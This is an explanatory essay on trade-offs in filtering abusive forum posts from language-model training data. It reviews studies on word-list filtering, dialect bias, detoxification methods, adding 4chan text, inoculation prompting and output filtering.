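A developer who doesn't want a fine-tuned model to write abuse can delete the abusive posts before training. The classifier that selects them will also flag some harmless slang and dialect, so deleting the flagged posts changes the model's style as well as how often it writes abuse. Researchers disagree about whether the reduction in abuse justifies the change in style.

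### The case for deleting abuse and the case for keeping it

People who filter mainly worry about scale. A member who insults people might write fifty posts a day, and moderators can ban him. A model that writes 100,000 replies a day at a forum's 8% rate of abuse would produce 8,000 abusive ones. On this view, copying a community accurately doesn't make it acceptable for a program to repeat its abuse. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), the DeepMind researchers Welbl, Glaese and colleagues apply this even to slurs that a group has reclaimed. They argue that a language model has no identity, so it isn't safe for it to use such words, although members of the group can. They accept that this would be the wrong rule for some applications.

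People who leave extreme posts in the corpus object that a cleaned model misrepresents the community it is meant to imitate. A moderation team that used a cleaned model to estimate its workload would hire too few moderators. Cleaning may also disadvantage the community's members. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, argue that speakers of African American English may have to switch to another dialect before a cleaned model works well for them. They also cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

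The two sides would disagree less if a filter could remove abuse and nothing else. Even that filter would change the voice of a board like /pol/, where abuse is a large part of how people talk, and the filters researchers have studied are far from perfect.

### What a word list removed from the web

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the text that a common filter had removed from C4, the web collection described earlier. The filter deleted every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled for search-engine autocompletion, and reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million.

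Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, while others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

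They then used a statistical model to estimate each document's dialect.

| Estimated dialect | Share of documents the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

If 30% of a forum's posts were in African American English and the rest in white-aligned English, deletion at these rates would cut the African American English share to 21%. The filter would probably delete a smaller share of forum posts than of web pages, because a short post is less likely than a long page to contain a listed word. The dialect model was also trained on tweets, so it may misjudge web pages.

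The word list wasn't the main reason African American English was scarce in C4. The dialect accounted for 0.07% of documents after filtering, and the figures imply only about 0.11% before. Still, Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. It also found that filters reduce harmful content but leave vulnerable groups more underrepresented.

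### What the cleaned models could no longer do

Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and, separately, on three versions of C4 that left out documents scoring above a toxicity limit on Perspective. They also tried filtering the output. The software generates up to four drafts and returns the first one that a separate toxicity classifier accepts, or the least toxic if it accepts none. The table shows how often at least one of 25 outputs was toxic, the worst-case measure that Gehman and colleagues introduced.

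| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Drop documents above 0.2 (keeps 85%) | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Drop documents above 0.05 (keeps 22%) | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Filter the output only | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Drop documents above 0.05 and filter the output | 1% | 1% | 8% |

Filtering the output worked better than throwing away 78% of the training data. The strictest data filter also weakened the model, which predicted text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic, so it became especially poor at predicting the kind of text found on a hostile forum.

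Filtering also raised the loss more for some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about female actors. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and their loss increased the most. Tweets in African American English were already harder for the model to predict than white-aligned ones, and the gap grew.

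Welbl and colleagues also show that the loss can miss this kind of damage. If an output filter accepts any given post with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a post of n tokens can rise by at most

−(ln ε) / n

A filter that rejected 99% of the posts about one group would raise the loss on a 100-token post by at most 0.046 per token, compared with a typical loss of about 2.4. The loss would barely change even though the group had almost vanished from the output, so counting posts about each group or in each register is a better check than the loss.

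Human raters found the cleaned models less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, most of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75 for toxicity were false positives. Of the outputs from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower these scores could delete mostly harmless text.

Xu and colleagues tested methods that clean an existing model, which is closer to forum fine-tuning. They applied four of them to a GPT-2 model:

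- further training on non-toxic comments
- adjusting the model's internal activity during generation, guided by a toxicity classifier
- combining the model's token probabilities with those of a second, smaller model
- generating ten drafts and returning the least toxic

All four methods reduced toxicity. The researchers also measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, on harmless tweets. Adjusting the model's internal activity multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for white-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African American English as on white-aligned English. The second-model method raised that ratio to nearly 400 at the strongest setting shown. That setting would be useless in practice, but the gap widened steadily as the strength increased.

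Some of the increase is unrelated to dialect, because the methods were trained on news-site comments and tested on tweets. But the African American English tweets were paired with white-aligned versions of the same messages, so differences in topic can't explain the gap between the dialects. Crowdworkers also compared continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect. One of the methods, training on non-toxic comments, is very close to fine-tuning on a forum with the abusive posts removed. It was the only method that didn't make the text less fluent, but like the others it made the model more likely to change the subject after an African American English opening.

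A model trained on cleaned text may also be worse at recognising abuse. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights on different selections of text, then fine-tuned each one on the same test tasks. The more toxic text they removed, the less toxic text the models wrote and the worse they were at identifying it. Average performance on question answering fell by 0.7% when they removed documents that scored above 0.9 for toxicity on Perspective (5% of the collection), and by 2.7% when they removed those above 0.3 (39%). The smaller amount of training data may explain part of this decline.

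The models best at identifying toxicity came from the opposite filter, which removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. Their question answering also improved by 1.7%. The models differed even though they all received the same fine-tuning, so later training hadn't made up for the missing text. For a developer who wants a model to help a forum's moderators, a filter that makes the model more polite could also make it worse at the job.

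### A filter that seems accurate

The evidence above comes mostly from general web text, so consider a hypothetical forum with 10,000 posts, of which 800 are abusive, 2,000 are harmless but use in-group language, and 7,200 are ordinary. Suppose a fairly good filter removes 90% of the abusive posts, 15% of the harmless in-group posts and none of the ordinary ones.

| Posts | Before | After | Share before | Share after |
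|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 800 | 80 | 8% | 0.9% |
| Harmless, in-group language | 2,000 | 1,700 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary | 7,200 | 7,200 | 72% | 80.2% |

The harmless in-group share hardly changes, but the filter has deleted 300 harmless posts. These are 15% of all harmless posts and 29% of everything it deleted. The second figure would be 63% on a forum with 200 abusive posts and the same 2,000 harmless ones, and 8% on one as hostile as /pol/, with 3,700 abusive posts. Filtering is therefore least efficient on forums with little abuse, where it is also least needed.

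Abusive posts contain slang too. If 600 of the 800 abusive posts use it, the number of posts with slang falls from 2,600 to 1,760, or 32%. Most of the lost posts are abuse that the developer meant to remove, but the model will still learn less of the slang.

The 300 deleted posts are also unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 400 of the harmless posts are banter containing reclaimed slurs, and the filter removes 240 of those and 60 of the other 1,600. The overall error rate is still 15%, but the filter has removed 60% of the banter. Developers should therefore check error rates for each register.

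Deleting a post also leaves its replies without context. If replies are spread evenly, about a tenth of the remaining posts reply to a deleted one. The developer can keep those replies or delete them too, as the makers of Meena did. Deleting them would remove roughly 900 more posts from this forum.

### Adding 4chan text on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing toxic text from the training data can make a model harder to detoxify later. A model has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so concepts have to share them. If toxic text is rare in the training data, the direction that represents toxicity inside the model may lie close to the directions of unrelated concepts. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then disturb those concepts too.

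The researchers call this overlap entanglement and measure it as the largest absolute cosine between one concept's direction and any other's. Entanglement is 0 when the concept is fully separate and 1 when it shares a direction with another. In a small model with 12 features in 4 dimensions, a rare feature's entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added more data about it.

To test the idea on language, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps. They then found the 30 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and steered each model by shifting those heads' activity away from toxicity at every token it generated.

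The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. ToxiGen concerns 13 demographic groups, and Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means that steering has damaged the model more.

| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
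| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan text | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan text | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan text | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan text | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic, as people who filter training data would expect. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model on both tests, with almost no damage to the model. Its advantage was less clear with stronger steering. When the two models were about equally damaged (losses of 2.85 and 2.88), the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

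The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text. Beyond that, steered toxicity rose again, though it stayed below the C4 model's. After preference training, the model with 10% 4chan text had a ToxiGen score of 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the model without it. After instruction training, the gap was much smaller, at 37.6 and 39.3, which suggests that a few thousand polite examples may do little to clean a forum model.

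Li and colleagues also report that 4chan text made a strongly steered model harder to attack with prompts designed to get harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the C4 model. With 200 prompts per model, this gap could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues trained one small model twice for each mixture, and no other group seems to have published a replication. The 4chan text also contained casual English, so toxicity may not be the only thing the model learned to represent better. Li and colleagues describe 4chan as almost completely toxic, but Papasavva and colleagues gave only 37% of the /pol/ posts in that dataset a toxicity score above 0.5. Most importantly, the 4chan text was part of the original training. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model on a forum can't change how that model first learned about toxicity, and the study doesn't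 show whether adding abusive posts during fine-tuning would help.

### Where in the process to intervene

Deleting posts is only one way to make a forum model less abusive. The methods act at different stages and treat ordinary text differently.

| Method | Effect on extreme text | Effect on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Delete posts | The model sees few examples | Loses whatever the classifier wrongly flags |
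| Cap posts per author | Heavy posters' abuse shrinks, other members' stays | Loses heavy posters' useful posts |
| Label abusive posts in training | The model learns to tie abuse to the label | Stays in the corpus, but wrongly labelled posts become tied to the label too |
| Steer during generation | Becomes less likely at every token | Shifts as well, most of all where it resembles abuse |
| Filter the output | The software rejects it after the model writes it | The software rejects whatever the classifier wrongly flags |

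A cap on posts per member doesn't need a classifier, so it can't mistake dialect for abuse. But in the earlier example of a forum with 30 heavy posters, 40% of the posts that a cap of seven discarded were not extreme, and the cap did nothing about the extreme posts of the other 970 members.

Developers can also rewrite abusive posts. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from /pol/ to remove the toxic content and keep the rest. The average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13. The rewritten posts remained about as varied as the originals, while posts that Gemini invented from scratch were much more alike. After a smaller Gemini model trained on the rewritten posts, Gemini Pro 1.5 failed to recognise the smaller model's replies as machine-written 31% of the time, up from 4.2%.

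That shows the model sounded more human, but not that it sounded like a member of /pol/. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained on the original posts or ask anyone who knew the board. A rewrite that keeps a post's facts but drops its sneering tone may have removed the most recognisable part. Replacing abusive posts with model-generated ones would be worse. According to *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025), one model used a single swear word over 15,000 times in the toxic text it generated, more than twice as often as the most common term in the human-written data.

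Labelling keeps the posts but tells the model what they are. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter base model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to dispute their opinions. They added an instruction to each training prompt asking for a mean or harassing reply, then left it out when testing the model. As with the requested insecure code in the experiments by Betley and colleagues, the instruction explains the bad behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to behave that way by default.

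Four of the five instructions lowered the harassment score compared with ordinary training followed by a request for polite replies. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, didn't work. Blunter wording worked better, and the replies became slightly more persuasive, though the AI judge may just rate polite replies higher. When the researchers used the method on Reddit data without the toxic behaviour, the model got worse at following instructions.

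Every training reply in this experiment was toxic. On a real forum, the developer would add the instruction only to abusive posts, and a classifier would mislabel some banter as abuse. The model would then tend to produce that banter only when prompted to be mean. In everyday use, the effect would be similar to deleting the banter from the corpus, but anyone who wanted the community's full voice could still ask for it.

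Steering leaves the corpus unchanged, and the developer can adjust its strength later. But it acts on every token, so a strong setting also distorts posts that contain no abuse. In the Li experiment, strong steering raised the 4chan model's perplexity on ordinary web text by about 84% (e^0.61). *UniDetox* (2025) found that several generation-time and weight-editing methods worked well on some models and poorly on others. The simplest approach it tested, starting the prompt with an instruction to be safe, hardly reduced toxicity in most of the models and made their output much less varied. Newer methods need less preparation. The one in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts only the numerical form of the input, not the model's weights.

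In theory, filtering a model's output with a classifier should produce the same mixture as using that classifier to delete posts before training. If a model copied the 10,000-post forum exactly and the classifier rejected 90% of its abusive replies and 15% of its harmless in-group replies, 0.9% of the remaining replies would be abusive and 18.9% would be harmless in-group ones, as in the table above. But the model has still learned from the whole forum, so the developer can read the rejected replies, find the banter among them and relax the filter without retraining.

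The rule for choosing a reply matters a great deal, however. Rejecting replies above a toxicity threshold leaves the others in their original proportions. Returning the least toxic of ten drafts, as Xu and colleagues did, favours whatever the classifier scores lowest. Suppose a fifth of a model's drafts contain harmless slang, and the classifier scores them as slightly more toxic than the rest but never marks them as abuse. A reply with slang would then appear only if all ten drafts had it, about once in ten million times (0.2^10).

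### Choosing a method for the purpose

For a research simulation, researchers should leave abusive posts in the training data, because the aim is to find out what the community would write and any filter would carry the classifier's mistakes into the results. They should sample at a temperature of 1, score the output afterwards, and keep the model private. If they are studying members rather than posts, capping the number of posts per author is better than filtering, because it changes how much each member's posts count without judging what they say.

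A tool for members, such as one that drafts replies or helps moderators, needs to understand the forum's slang and recognise its insults. Here it makes sense to keep the posts, label the abusive ones during training and apply an output filter with a threshold. Members should review a sample of the rejected replies, since they are most likely to notice when the filter blocks jokes. If a person reads each draft before posting it, the filter can be looser.

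The case for filtering is strongest for a public product, because its users haven't agreed to the forum's norms and may not recognise an insult as banter. Welbl and colleagues greatly reduced toxicity on hostile openings by both deleting the worst posts and filtering the output, and only a combination that added steering reduced it further. However, their strictest filter removed far more text than a forum could spare. A developer who filters this way should not present the model as speaking for the community.

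Steering and output filters run alongside the model, so if its weights are released, anyone who downloads them can leave out the filters and steering and get everything the model learned from the forum. Only measures taken during training then offer lasting protection, but cleaning the forum's posts doesn't remove abuse that the original model had already learned.
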